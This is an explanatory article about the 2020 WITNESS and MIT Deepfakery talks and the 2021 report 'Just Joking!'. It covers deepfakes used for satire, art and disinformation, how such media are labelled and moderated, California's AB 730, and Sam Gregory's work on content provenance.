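# Deepfakery and "Just Joking!": WITNESS and MIT on Deepfakes, Satire and Political Speech

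## Deepfakes, satire and the Deepfakery talks of 2020

Deepfakery was a series of seven online talks about deepfakes, satire, art and disinformation. The human rights organisation WITNESS and the Co-Creation Studio, part of the Open Documentary Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), streamed the talks between 27 August and 8 October 2020. The difficulty behind the series was that a satirist and a propagandist can use the same software to make the same politician appear to say the same words.

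A deepfake is an image, recording or video in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. The name comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who in November 2017 opened a forum for swapping famous women's faces into pornography. Synthetic media is the broader term for anything people make or alter with AI, whatever the purpose. WITNESS's *Backgrounder* (2022) describes a common method of the time, which uses two neural networks. One generates fakes and the other is trained to detect them. Each detection is used to correct the first network, and after enough rounds its fakes become hard to detect.

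A shallowfake is a video that misleads without AI, for example because someone has slowed it down, cut a sentence out of it, or posted it unaltered under a false caption. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, credit the word to Sam Gregory, WITNESS's programme director at the time of the talks. One of their examples is a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed until she sounded drunk. It drew 2.2 million views in two days on one Facebook page.

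Satire uses humour or exaggeration to criticise people, institutions or ideas. Parody imitates a person or a work for comic or critical effect, and satirists often use it. The Brazilian satirist Bruno Sartori made a deepfake of President Jair Bolsonaro singing a children's song. The video was parody because it imitated Bolsonaro. It was also satire because Sartori used it to criticise Bolsonaro's way of governing as childish, as he explained in Global Voices' *A Brazilian journalist uses deepfake to make political satire* (2019).

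### What WITNESS had heard before the talks

WITNESS began in the 1990s, after a bystander filmed an incident of police violence. It helps people film abuses, such as war crimes and police violence, in a way that holds up as evidence, so it has a stake in whether people go on believing video. The Co-Creation Studio studies and supports media that people make together, across communities and disciplines. Its co-founder, the documentary maker Katerina Cizek, had worked with Gregory on *Seeing Is Believing* (2002), a film about handheld cameras and human rights. They nicknamed the new project "Seeing isn't Believing".

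WITNESS had been working on deepfakes since 2018 under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". The first of the twelve recommendations in its *Prepare, Don't Panic* is to calm the rhetoric, and the second is to deal with the harm that deepfakes already do, above all to women. Cizek (2019) quoted Gregory's reason for the slogan in *Deepfakery*, which announced the series and has a printed date one year too early. Gregory said that talk of the "end of truth" helps people who already want everyone to believe nothing. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

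The programme consisted largely of workshops. WITNESS held one in São Paulo in July 2019 and another in Pretoria that November. Johnson's *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* (2020) describes the Pretoria workshop. Meetings on South East Asia and the United States followed in 2020, according to Jackson and Castellanos's *Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Generative AI and Synthetic Media* (2023). The São Paulo meeting, attended by more than 25 journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists, is the best documented. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2019), they expected attacks on the credibility of journalists and social movement leaders, sexual fakes of public figures, and court cases in which a lawyer could dismiss a real video. They also feared that there would be more falsehoods than any newsroom could check.

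Some of their complaints were more practical. Nobody could yet run a reverse search on a video that arrived over WhatsApp, so journalists could not catch even shallowfakes, which made a deepfake detector "a luxury". By 2022 WITNESS had held workshops and trainings with more than 500 people, who added that local politicians were especially exposed because they had many pictures online and few staff to defend them. These workshops and trainings recorded what informed people feared after hearing a presentation on the subject, but did not measure how often any of it happened. In São Paulo, the organisers themselves noted that people were not yet using deepfakes widely for disinformation.

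Humour had already served as a teaching aid in São Paulo. The designer Marlus Araújo showed a museum installation that let visitors control Bolsonaro's face live by moving their own in front of a webcam, and Sartori played his videos. Participants suggested that satirists like Sartori could explain the technology to the public without frightening anyone.

### Why satire, when nearly every deepfake was pornography

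The number most people quoted in 2020 came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In the summer of 2019, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly double the 7,964 of the previous December, and found that 96% were pornographic. Every person they identified in the videos on the largest dedicated sites was a woman. By their figures, only about 620 videos were not pornographic, which seems too few to justify seven talks centred on satire.

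The count has limits, though, and could easily have missed political satire. Henry Ajder, who led the research, said in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that his team had mostly skipped the dark web and had not gone far beyond English-language sites. For non-pornographic videos, they looked at four hosting sites, and on YouTube, the largest, they counted only channels that specialised in deepfakes. Sartori was posting on Twitter and in private Facebook groups, and the best-known art deepfake of that year appeared on Instagram.

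Consent is a better reason for studying satire separately. Sexual deepfakes wrong the people in them because those people never agreed, and a rule requiring permission would deal with nearly all of the 96%. The same rule would not work for satire, because no satirist can be expected to ask a president for permission to mock him. Any rule for political deepfakes has to depend on something else, such as whether the maker deceived people or whom the video hurt. In a later working paper, described in Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*, researchers reviewed a database of political deepfakes, with particular attention to the 2024 US presidential election, and judged that most were not intended to mislead anyone.

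### The seven sessions

The schedule in WITNESS's *Deepfakery*, where the recordings are also available, runs as follows.

| | Date (2020) | Session | Speakers | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 August | Faking the powerful | Bill Posters, Daniel Howe, Stephanie Lepp | Sam Gregory |
| 2 | 3 September | Not funny anymore | Jane Lytvynenko, Karen Hao, Brandi Collins-Dexter | Corin Faife |
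| 3 | 8 September | AI-generated face doubles in documentary | David France | Katerina Cizek |
| 4 | 17 September | Boundary lines? | Samantha Cole, Nina Schick, Megha Rajagopalan | Assia Boundaoui |
| 5 | 24 September | Manipulating memories | Francesca Panetta, Halsey Burgund, James Coupe, Yvonne Ng | William Uricchio |
| 6 | 1 October | Still funny? Satire and human rights globally | Julie Owono, Evelyn Aswad, Adebayo Okeowo | Sam Gregory |
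| 7 | 8 October | Still funny? Political satire in Brazil | Bruno Sartori | Victor Ribeiro, Sam Gregory |

The MIT Open Documentary Lab uses the same numbering. The summary in Immerse, an online magazine connected with the lab, covers only the first six. Gregory, who led WITNESS's work on deepfakes, served as organiser and host. He moderated two of the four sessions about satire and co-moderated a third. Elsewhere, he argued for protecting parody while responding to deception.

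### Lepp, Posters and the label

Gregory's first guests were three artists who had made powerful people appear to say things they never said. One was Barnaby Francis, a UK-based artist and activist who works under the name Bill Posters. He and the artist and programmer Daniel Howe had made Spectre, an installation about the business of using people's data to influence them. Bill Posters' *‘Spectre’ Launches* (2019) describes six black monoliths, each 2.2 metres high, which went on show in Sheffield in June 2019 and used visitors' own data to decide what to show them. The installation included deepfakes of celebrities. In one, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appears to say that "whoever controls the data, controls the future", as transcribed in PolitiFact's fact-check of the video.

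In *On Deep Fakes & Transparency* (2019), Posters explains that an actor records the new speech on camera, a machine-learning system tracks the actor's mouth, and the software merges those movements into an existing clip. Only the lower part of the face is synthetic, and about 90% of the picture is unchanged. For the Zuckerberg video, the pair used a real 2017 address about Russian interference in elections.

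They posted the video on Instagram, and it went viral around 10 June. In *The Zuckerberg Deepfake Heard Around The World*, Posters considers it part of the work's success that Facebook and Instagram then had to make official statements. He told Digital Trends, in *Prophet or puppet-master?*, that he had put the video there to test the company's policy of leaving deepfakes up. The platforms responded inconsistently. Posters recounts that Facebook and Instagram classed the Zuckerberg piece as misinformation, although its makers had declared it art, while Facebook refused to remove the slowed Pelosi video. YouTube took down the duo's Kim Kardashian deepfake after a copyright claim from the publisher Condé Nast.

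Stephanie Lepp, the third guest, made gentler deepfakes. In her series *Deep Reckonings*, public figures face up to what they have done. Zuckerberg doubts his faith in technology, and the US Supreme Court judge Brett Kavanaugh struggles with how he answered allegations of sexual assault. The faces are synthetic and the voices belong to actors. According to PRINT's *The Daily Heller*, Lepp marks each video as fake with opening and closing credits and a watermark, and her Zuckerberg also tells viewers that the video is fake.

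Ajder and Glick (2021) report in *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* that the two artists disagreed about labels. Lepp thought hers brought out the real strength of the medium, which is that a fake can move people who know it is fake. Posters would not put text in front of his videos because he thought a warning would weaken their rhetorical power, and he wanted to preserve their realism. He also wanted gatekeepers such as Facebook to have to decide what they were looking at.

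This is partly because the works have different purposes. *Deep Reckonings* is meant to help viewers imagine a better Kavanaugh, which they can do only if they know the real one never said these things. Spectre depends on viewers briefly doubting whether what they see is real. If the Zuckerberg video had opened with a disclaimer, Facebook would have had very little to decide, and the video would not have worked as a test of the company.

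But Lepp also made a claim about viewers in general, and her evidence for it was thin. In 2019 she had written an imaginary confession for Pope Francis and released it on her podcast, performed by an actor and clearly labelled as fiction. According to Noorderlicht's *Deep Reckonings*, survivors of sexual abuse by clergy told her that it comforted them. This shows that fiction can console, but these people had chosen to listen to her podcast, and they heard an actor's performance rather than a deepfake. Neither artist had measured whether a watermarked deepfake works as well as an unmarked one on a stranger scrolling past. Lepp herself told PRINT that no journalist had ever asked her about the scripts because everyone wanted to discuss the technology, which counts at least a little against the view that knowing about the fakery does not weaken a deepfake's effect.

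Bill Posters's disclosure had a different weakness because it appeared only outside the frame. The Instagram post carried the hashtag #deepfake, and he had announced the project in a press release. But the caption is lost when somebody saves the clip and posts it again. This loss of context is the ordinary way a joke becomes a rumour without anyone intending it. Lepp's watermark had a fair chance of surviving a repost.

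Immerse quotes Howe as saying that synthetic media of some sort is almost as old as media itself, and that artists and satirists have long worked in the space between new technology and public debate.

### When the joke is an excuse

A week later three people who dealt with disinformation for a living took up the other side. MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Deepfakes, parody, and disinformation* lists their subjects: where parody shades into falsehood, what counts as fair use (the rule in US copyright law that permits some borrowing without a licence), and how people exploit the satire defence. The satire defence is the claim that a video was only a joke, made to avoid responsibility for deception or harm. WITNESS and the studio later took it as the title of their report, *Just Joking!*

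Jane Lytvynenko, a reporter at BuzzFeed News, thought video more dangerous than text because it is easy to take out of context and caption falsely, and because people's gut instinct is to believe what they see. If she is right, a satirist who works in realistic video takes a risk that a cartoonist does not, even if both are honest. Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* said that arguments about satire tend to overlook the advertising industry, which was looking at the same humour as a way into popular conversation. She wanted people to agree on what counts as a deepfake before drawing ethical lines around it.

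Brandi Collins-Dexter, of the US racial justice group Color of Change, said in remarks quoted by Immerse that Black Americans of all ages are more likely to adopt new technology and to share what they find there, and that humour, parody and satire are often part of that exchange. This complicates attempts to solve the problem with stricter moderation. Moderators who do not share a community's humour will mistake some of its jokes for lies, and the people who joke most will lose the most posts. Deceivers who copy that humour may also find a ready audience, although it is unclear from the summary whether Collins-Dexter drew that conclusion.

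### Faces lent for protection, and faces taken

*Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), the subject of the third session, is a documentary about activists who smuggle gay men and lesbians out of Chechnya, a Russian republic where the authorities persecute them. Its director, David France, had promised the people he filmed that their mothers would not recognise them. In befores & afters' *How ‘Welcome to Chechnya’ used A.I. and machine learning techniques* (2021), France recalls trying filters, digital glasses and painted masks to keep that promise. The filters that enlarged a nose or reshaped a face made people easier to recognise, because they drew attention to the features a mother would know, and the masks that did hide people took away their humanity.

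The visual effects supervisor Ryan Laney found another way to disguise the people in the film. France recruited volunteers, mostly queer activists in New York, to lend their faces. Laney's team listed the 23 people who needed cover and every kind of light they appeared in, then spent a week filming the volunteers in matching conditions. Nine cameras recorded each face from all sides, according to News Sniffer's *Deepfake Technology Enters the Documentary World*. A deep-learning system then matched the two sets of footage, so that the volunteer's features moved with the expressions of the person in the film. Before committing to the method, France had a laboratory at Dartmouth College test it on about 200 viewers. Laney had expected the soft, altered faces to disturb them, but they found these slightly less unsettling than the bare faces, which made them worry about the person's safety.

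France dislikes the word deepfake for what he did, telling befores & afters that "deepfake is the crime, not the technique". He has a point under the definition given above, since the film changes his subjects' faces but not what they said or did. That makes it synthetic media but not a deepfake. Laney's test, which is consent, gives the same result for this film, but it would class Spectre and most political satire as deepfakes.

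Lepp and Posters could also learn from the film, which discloses its alterations within the picture without spoiling it. An opening card tells viewers about the disguises, and a faint halo stays around each altered face afterwards. France and Laney exaggerated the halo in roughly the first twenty shots, and their editor removed some dialogue there so that people would look at faces instead of reading subtitles. Teaching viewers to notice the halo takes several minutes, however, which is too long for a clip on Instagram.

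The fourth session covered fakes that people use against others. Samantha Cole of *Vice*, who first reported on deepfakes in 2017, said the makers she talked to were people keen to try a new toy, not machine-learning experts, and that they had overlooked consent. Nina Schick had just published a book subtitled *The Coming Infocalypse*, the sort of language WITNESS was asking people to drop. Megha Rajagopalan of BuzzFeed News, who had reported on surveillance by authoritarian governments, asked how much more such a government could do if it could invent a whole conversation to incriminate a journalist or an activist. Her question is hard to answer with labels and fact-checks. Most proposals for these assume a free press that will use them, and in a country with a censored press, nobody is in a position to publish the correction.

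The fifth talk was about history. Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund had made *In Event of Moon Disaster*, in which a deepfake of President Richard Nixon reads the real speech his staff prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died on the moon. According to Immerse, Panetta worried that the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had no rules yet for members who lend their voices to altered characters.

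### Satire outside the United States and Europe

For the sixth session, Gregory invited two lawyers and the head of a digital rights group to apply human rights standards to deepfakes and satire. MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Deepfakes, Satire and Global Human Rights* notes that Julie Owono, of Internet Sans Frontières, and Evelyn Aswad, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, sat on Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what to remove. The third guest, human rights lawyer Adebayo Okeowo, ran WITNESS's work in Africa.

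Okeowo argued that the continent's immediate problem was shallowfakes. Old or unrelated footage went viral under false captions, and few people knew how to check it, so he repeatedly stressed media literacy. A law or platform rule that covers only AI would not address most of this problem.

Suspicion of deepfakes had already done damage in Africa, over a video that may have been authentic. At the end of 2018 the government of Gabon released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, whom the public had not seen for months. He looked strange, and a Gabonese politician and many others online declared the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Ajder and colleagues, whose company advised on the case, write that forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. The government said that Bongo had suffered a stroke.

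Sartori was the only guest in the last session. He comes from Unaí, a town of 75,000 in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and had been making comic videos for about fifteen years, at first by drawing each frame in Paintbrush. He began making deepfakes in 2018. In São Paulo in 2019, he told WITNESS that a year earlier his computer had needed about 30 days to learn a face at 64 by 64 pixels. By then it took four days at 256 by 256, using about 4,000 images. After that, a new video could take less than two hours.

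Sartori's breakthrough came in May 2019, after Bolsonaro bungled his own campaign slogan while accepting an award in Dallas, putting the United States beside Brazil "above everything". Bolsonaro reminded Sartori of Chapulín Colorado, the bumbling superhero of a Mexican television comedy popular in Brazil, so he made a video that gave the character the president's face and voice. By his account, two million people watched it within a day. Threats increased as his audience grew. He told Global Voices that people stole his emails, tried to get into his accounts from the Netherlands and Thailand, and planted a contact in his phone with a message about a coffin. He considered this a natural part of the job. He said he targeted Bolsonaro because he was president, not out of personal animosity. His greatest worry about the technology was revenge pornography.

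Sartori thought viewers could see for themselves that his videos were not meant to forge reality, which is easy to accept when the video shows a president in a superhero suit. The absurdity signals that the video is fake, as Lepp's watermark does, but it can't be cropped out. Still, the joke works best for people who know the show and heard about the slogan. Another of his early videos put Bolsonaro's face on an orange, which makes sense only to those who know that Brazilians call the front men in corruption schemes *laranjas*, oranges. He did not always choose absurd images. On a television comedy show, he appeared in a live video call as Sérgio Moro, the justice minister, with Moro's face and voice. The writer who documented the São Paulo workshop for WITNESS found the call very realistic and, in spite of the jokes, scary.

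## The 2021 report Just Joking!: its cases and questions

After the talks, WITNESS and the Co-Creation Studio looked for someone to write a report on what they called the "grey lines" between satire, political critique and gaslighting. Gaslighting means making people doubt what they saw or know, and the project used the word for malice disguised as humour. The word was still in the report's title when the partners previewed their findings in 2021, as MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Just Joking!* shows, but they dropped it before publishing the report that December.

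According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, Henry Ajder led the research for *Just Joking!* and co-wrote it with Joshua Glick, and Sam Gregory and Katerina Cizek produced it. Ajder had run Deeptrace's count of deepfakes. Glick, a film scholar at Hendrix College in Arkansas, had designed an online course on deepfakes and media literacy. *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* is an excerpt from *Just Joking!*.

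Ajder and Glick analysed more than seventy recent cases for *Just Joking!*, which the team chose for variety. The film festival Double Exposure promised "some funny/some not, some satirical/some not" in *Deep Fakery and Satire*, its notice for one of the previews. The Deeptrace count was a different kind of work, which Ajder described to Angler (2021), in *Henry Ajder*, as the first research to map deepfakes comprehensively.

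The report's seventy cases show the range of things people do with deepfakes, but not how common each use is, because the researchers chose which cases to include. The collection therefore can't confirm WITNESS's claim that people "increasingly" call a video satire after it has done harm, or the claim in its 2022 backgrounder that deepfakes are a growing form of social and political criticism. Both may well be true, but showing a trend requires at least two counts made by the same rules. The database study described by Tech Policy Press is better suited to measuring frequency. It also found many videos made to improve a candidate's reputation.

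### Mocking the powerful, and hiding behind the joke

WITNESS's executive summary, *¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales*, presents the report's central contrast most clearly. Some people use deepfakes to mock authoritarian leaders, or to bring victims of injustice back to life on screen to demand action. Others use comedy as "both a sword and a shield", in the words of the English announcement. They attack marginalised communities or glorify the powerful, then tell anyone who objects that they were only joking. WITNESS adds in the backgrounder that they also blame the audience for failing to get the joke.

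Considering whom a deepfake targets helps moderators, who can't see a maker's intentions but can usually tell a president from a persecuted minority. However, many deepfakes involve neither, and a joke made in good faith about a president can still fool people. The backgrounder accounts for this second problem with a separate category, accidental misuse, for clips that lose their context.

### Cruise, Peterson, Jay-Z and Bourdain

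By 2021 anyone with a phone could make a simple deepfake. Ajder and Glick describe apps such as Wombo, which made a portrait sing, and Reface, which put a face into an existing clip. These apps could work from one picture, but most offered only a fixed set of templates. The results were often grainy and glitchy, which some fans considered part of the fun. More polished videos required software such as DeepFaceLab, skill, expensive hardware and many more images.

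The DeepTomCruise videos were among the more polished cases. In early 2021 the visual effects designer Chris Ume and the Tom Cruise impersonator Miles Fisher posted clips on TikTok in which Cruise seems to play golf, perform a magic trick and imitate a snapping turtle. They did not intend to deceive anyone, and the account's name indicated that the clips were deepfakes. But the clips spread beyond the account, and some people who saw them elsewhere believed they were watching Cruise.

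NotJordanPeterson was a website where visitors could type in text and hear it in the voice of Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist and free-speech advocate. Peterson threatened to sue, warning that "the sanctity of your voice, and your image, is at serious risk", and the owners quickly gave in. Ajder and Glick enjoy the irony but take his worry seriously. They cite a *Wired* article in which Ajder and Nina Schick argued that the more open an app is, the more easily people can abuse it. Wombo's users choose from a list of songs, but the owners of NotJordanPeterson could not know whether a visitor would type a limerick or a confession to a crime.

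Jay-Z had less success than Peterson. A YouTube creator called Vocal Synthesis had made recordings in which the rapper appears to perform "To be, or not to be" and Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire". Jay-Z sent a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove their work. Google, which owns YouTube, eventually rejected the notice.

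The Anthony Bourdain case does not involve a joke. In *Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about the late chef and television presenter, a synthetic version of Bourdain's voice reads a despairing email he had sent to a friend, the artist David Choe. Bourdain never recorded the words, and the director, Morgan Neville, did not disclose in the film that the voice was synthetic. Neville said he had the estate's consent through Bourdain's widow, Ottavia Busia, who denied it on Twitter. He had also told the *New Yorker* that "we can have a documentary ethics panel about it later", which many people found flippant.

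In one sense *Roadrunner* falsified the least of the four, since the words were genuine. It still caused a scandal, probably because people watching a documentary expect a voice to be a recording unless they are told otherwise. David France had made much larger changes to the faces in *Welcome to Chechnya*, but he disclosed them.

None of these cases attacks a marginalised group or has much to do with mocking a government. Three of the people were living celebrities who could defend themselves, and the fourth was dead. The cases are therefore useful for thinking about consent and labels, but they do little to test the report's central contrast.

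### The labelling dilemma

A newspaper could print a caption under a spoof, and a television presenter could signal the joke when introducing one, but clips on social media often appear without any such context. According to Ajder and Glick, this leaves makers with a dilemma, because a watermark or opening warning might ruin the satire, while viewers and the moderators who decide whether the clip stays up might miss a subtler signal.

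DeepTomCruise is a real example of people missing a subtle label. The idea that a clear label spoils the joke has weaker support. It comes mainly from artists such as Bill Posters, and Stephanie Lepp thought the opposite. Ajder and Glick write only that labels "might" have this effect, and they ask for more research on the risks and benefits.

How much a label weakens a joke must also depend on the joke. Much of the pleasure of DeepTomCruise is in seeing how well Ume and Fisher made it, and viewers can appreciate that only if they know it is fake. A small watermark in every frame would have done the joke little harm and would have stayed on the clip when people shared it. Posters's Zuckerberg video, by contrast, depended on viewers being unsure whether it was real. A glitchy meme of Nicolas Cage in somebody else's film hardly needs a label, because the glitches show that it is fake. But WITNESS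 warned in 2022 that such glitches were mistakes made by current software and would disappear.

Sound is harder to label than video. An audio recording has nowhere to show a visible watermark, and a spoken warning interrupts the performance. Someone who hears only the audio of the Jay-Z recordings or Bourdain's email has only the words to judge by.

### Why automated moderation handles parody badly

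A parody has to resemble its target to be recognisable, and copyright software is designed to detect resemblance. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with files supplied by rights holders, so it can establish that a video contains part of someone else's footage. Whether the borrowing is fair use depends partly on why the maker borrowed it, which comparing files can't determine. Ajder and Glick note that the system has difficulty distinguishing fair use from infringement.

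*Just Joking!* also raises the concern that people could exploit this weakness on purpose. Someone who dislikes a satirical video can file a copyright complaint instead of arguing that the satire is unfair, and a maker who can't afford a court case may give up. Condé Nast's claim against the Kim Kardashian deepfake by Posters and Daniel Howe had already shown how effective a complaint could be, whatever its motive.

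Deepfake detection software does not solve the problem either. Even a perfect detector would only show a moderator that Bruno Sartori's video of a singing Bolsonaro is synthetic, which Sartori would readily confirm. Detectors at the time were also far from perfect, and WITNESS cautioned that they were less reliable when the technique was unknown and on the compressed, low-resolution video that people share.

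The remaining option is human judgement, but Ajder and Glick think the large platforms would need to hire and train many more moderators than they were willing to pay for. Brandi Collins-Dexter's remarks about humour in Black communities suggest that having more moderators would not be enough on its own.

### The twenty-one questions

The report ends with 21 questions in five groups. They are shortened here from WITNESS's Spanish summary.

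| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Consent (6) | When, if ever, does a maker need consent to deepfake someone in power? Does photorealism create a need for consent that other parody does not? Can a person meaningfully agree to let someone else use their image in any way at all? When is it acceptable to deepfake the dead? When is a deepfake of another person completely unacceptable? What practical steps would help separate satire from malice disguised as humour? |
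| Disclosure and intent (5) | Should makers have to label every deepfake, and would that weaken satire and art? How can they reveal the process without spoiling the work? How should toolmakers, creators and platforms share the job? Should a crude deepfake that fools only a few people count the same as one meant to deceive or harm? How does a platform's design affect whether viewers grasp a video's origin, style and intent? |
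| Attacks and unequal impact (2) | How do attacks affect the Global South, and marginalised communities elsewhere? How can platforms and governments use human rights standards in practical decisions? |
| Moderation (4) | What approach works worldwide and respects human rights law? How can platforms stop automated moderation and mistaken fact-checks from discrediting AI art? How do their policies affect regions with different ideas of satire? Should the law hold deepfake apps to a common code of practice? |
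| Law (4) | What part should governments play in regulating how media circulate? Should they ban deepfakes from political campaigns? How might people use copyright and defamation law as a pretext for suppressing creative work? How can democracies avoid both deepfake panic and rules that restrict satire and journalism too much? |

*Just Joking!* has six questions about consent and two about attacks, one of which is about human rights standards in general. That balance is odd for a report so concerned with marginalised people.

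Jay-Z's complaint is a useful test of the questions. He had obviously not consented to the recordings. The opening question on consent is about people in power, but Jay-Z, though rich and famous, holds no political office, and the recordings do not criticise him. The excuse for not asking permission is therefore weaker than it was for Sartori's deepfakes of Bolsonaro. But a human impressionist could have performed the same soliloquy without asking, so any objection has to rest on how exact the copy is. The report's question about this mentions photorealism, which does not cover voices.

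Vocal Synthesis did about as well as DeepTomCruise on disclosure. The creator's name made the method plain to anyone who found the recordings on YouTube, but it was just as easy to lose when somebody copied them. A rapper reciting Hamlet is unlikely enough to make people suspicious, but a rapper's cover of a Billy Joel song isn't.

The case suggests that copyright software may wrongly flag a parody that reuses real footage, as the Kardashian video did, and miss a newly generated performance, which probably matches nothing on file. Someone at Google had to review Jay-Z's notice, whether to judge the claim itself or to check the paperwork, and few complaints get as much attention as a star's.

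The report's questions about law fit this case best. US copyright protects works such as songs and recordings, not the sound of a person's voice. Jay-Z owned neither Shakespeare's lines, which are in the public domain, nor the song, which was Joel's. He might have had an argument about the recordings used to train the system, but his complaint seems to be more about impersonation, and copyright was the closest law available. Ajder and Glick are more concerned about who might use copyright this way next. Vocal Synthesis had also made fake recordings of Queen Elizabeth II reading Sex Pistols lyrics and of the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson reading the manifesto of the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. If Jay-Z's notice had worked, Carlson could have tried the same. The Carlson recording is the closest of these to political satire, and also the most likely to do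 damage out of context, because a listener could believe it was real.

### California's AB 730

Ajder and Glick use California's AB 730 as their example of an election law and say it bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election. The period is 60 days, both in the California Legislature's *AB 730* (2019) and in the 2025 text of the law published by FindLaw. A satirist relying on the report would therefore wrongly think that the ban does not cover a video released six weeks before polling day.

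The law also applies only to people who distribute "materially deceptive" media about a candidate with actual malice and the intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter, so it doesn't ban all political deepfakes. Metwally explains in *Manipulated Media* that a doctored photo, video or audio clip is deceptive if it would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different impression from the original. This definition also covers some shallowfakes. The law was due to expire at the start of 2023, but lawmakers extended it to 2027 and amended it again through the California Legislature's *AB 686* (2026), which the governor approved in September 2026.

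*AB 686*, the California Senate's analysis of the newer bill, confirms that satire and parody are exempt. In US law, actual malice means knowing that something is false or not caring whether it is, and everyone who makes a satirical deepfake knows that it is false. Many satirists would also gladly injure a politician's reputation. If their video is realistic enough to deceive, the exemption may be the only legal difference between them and a propagandist, who can claim it too. A judge would then have to answer the report's question about how to tell satire from disguised malice, which the report leaves open.

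AB 730 poses less risk to platforms because it leaves intact their protection under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Ajder and Glick link the companies' hands-off approach to that protection, which they note many critics wanted Congress to revisit.

### Ending with questions

Just Joking! had good reasons not to end with rules. The cases could not show how often labels fail or how many people a given joke deceives, so any firm threshold would have been a guess. People also expect different things from a TikTok account and a documentary. And a definition of deceptive humour can be dangerous if misused. WITNESS warned in its backgrounder about laws that define forgery so broadly that they include satire, or that let governments decide what is fake. WITNESS said it planned to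 bring in people from many fields over the following months to work on answers, which would have had little point if Ajder and Glick had already written them.

But the cases offer at least partial answers to some of the questions. DeepTomCruise is a strong argument for putting the label in the video instead of in the account name. The trouble with Content ID is a reason to have a person check any parody claim before a platform removes a video. Ajder and Glick could have recommended both without settling what satire is.

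The people who most needed such advice, those who write and enforce platforms' rules, were among the report's readers. TSPA, a professional association for this work, includes the report in its reading list *Mis Disinformation*. Suppose a moderator finds the Carlson recording on a stranger's account, with no label and thousands of shares. The moderator has to leave it up, label it, limit its spread or remove it, probably that day and without knowing why anyone posted it. The 21 questions reasonably cover what to consider, but there is no guidance on which considerations should weigh most, or what to do when the maker's intention is unknown.

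WITNESS went further in the backgrounder, last updated in March 2022, where it argued that platforms should flag malicious deepfakes, show them to fewer people and, in the worst cases, remove them. It also wanted these decisions to be open to appeal. Its list of open questions still included how a platform would tell malicious deepfakes from parody.

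## Sam Gregory's case for protecting parody and acting against deception

Since the Deepfakery talks, Sam Gregory had been working on how to tell a malicious deepfake from a parody, a question WITNESS left open in 2022. WITNESS says he became its executive director in early 2023 and stepped down on 28 August 2026. He is now a visiting scholar at American University, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory*. His statements on satire come from interviews, a press announcement and testimony to Congress, and their emphasis changed over the years.

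### A weapon of the weak

The earliest is DW's *In-Depth Interview*, from the innovation site of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. It is undated, but Gregory spoke of the talks as a current project and of Donald Trump as president, which suggests autumn 2020 or soon after. He called satire "an incredibly powerful weapon of the weak against the powerful".

In his example, though, the makers were open about the joke. Some American websites state at the top of the page that they publish satire, but hardly anyone sees that page. People see the meme after Trump has retweeted it, when it looks like a real claim. His retweet turned the joke into a falsehood, whether or not he meant it to.

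In WITNESS's December 2021 announcement of *Just Joking!*, Gregory said its research had found cases where "claims of humor disguise gaslighting and malice". He concluded that people should protect the creative and political power of satirical deepfakes, and also demand that platforms, app-makers and others take "consistent approaches" to deceptive and malicious forgeries. App-makers are included because they make choices before a video reaches any platform. Gregory had asked in the DW interview whether developers were adding watermarks, keeping a link to the original footage and thinking about consent from the start.

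Gregory's arguments for protecting parody and acting against deception rest on the same concern about power, rather than on a compromise between free speech and safety. Satire lets people without power answer those who have it, while deception and the liar's dividend tend to favor the powerful. Gregory told DW that the ability to call everything false "benefits the powerful, not the weak".

WITNESS later saw this happen through the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force it set up, which passes disputed recordings from journalists and human rights defenders to forensic experts. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) reports Gregory's description of three of its audio cases. In one recording, a politician called a voter gullible and encouraged lying to them, and it proved to be real. In another, a military leader seemed to call over a walkie-talkie for the bombing of civilians, and the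 experts could not tell whether it was authentic. In the third, a politician dismissed genuine recordings as AI. Gregory had already told Congress in 2023 that WITNESS met the liar's dividend more often than anything else when it analysed claims of deepfakes. But people send WITNESS recordings that somebody disputes, so its caseload would contain many such claims even if they were rare elsewhere.

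### How a video was made, not who made it

*Advances in Deepfake Technology* (Gregory, 2023) gives the fullest account of what consistent rules should be. It is Sam Gregory's written testimony for a US House subcommittee hearing on 8 November 2023, and much of it concerns provenance, a record of how people made and edited a piece of media.

Visible labels are easy to crop out, so Gregory also wanted information that software can read. One method attaches a record to the file when a camera or an AI tool creates it. Editing programs then add their changes to it, and a cryptographic signature makes the record hard to alter undetected. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has written a standard for this, and Gregory co-chaired its taskforce on threats and harms. The other method hides a watermark in the pixels. It can survive cropping and compression, but one company's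 software may not detect another company's watermark, and anyone using an open-source model may be able to delete the line of code that adds it. Gregory expected any effective system to combine signed records with watermarks or visible labels.

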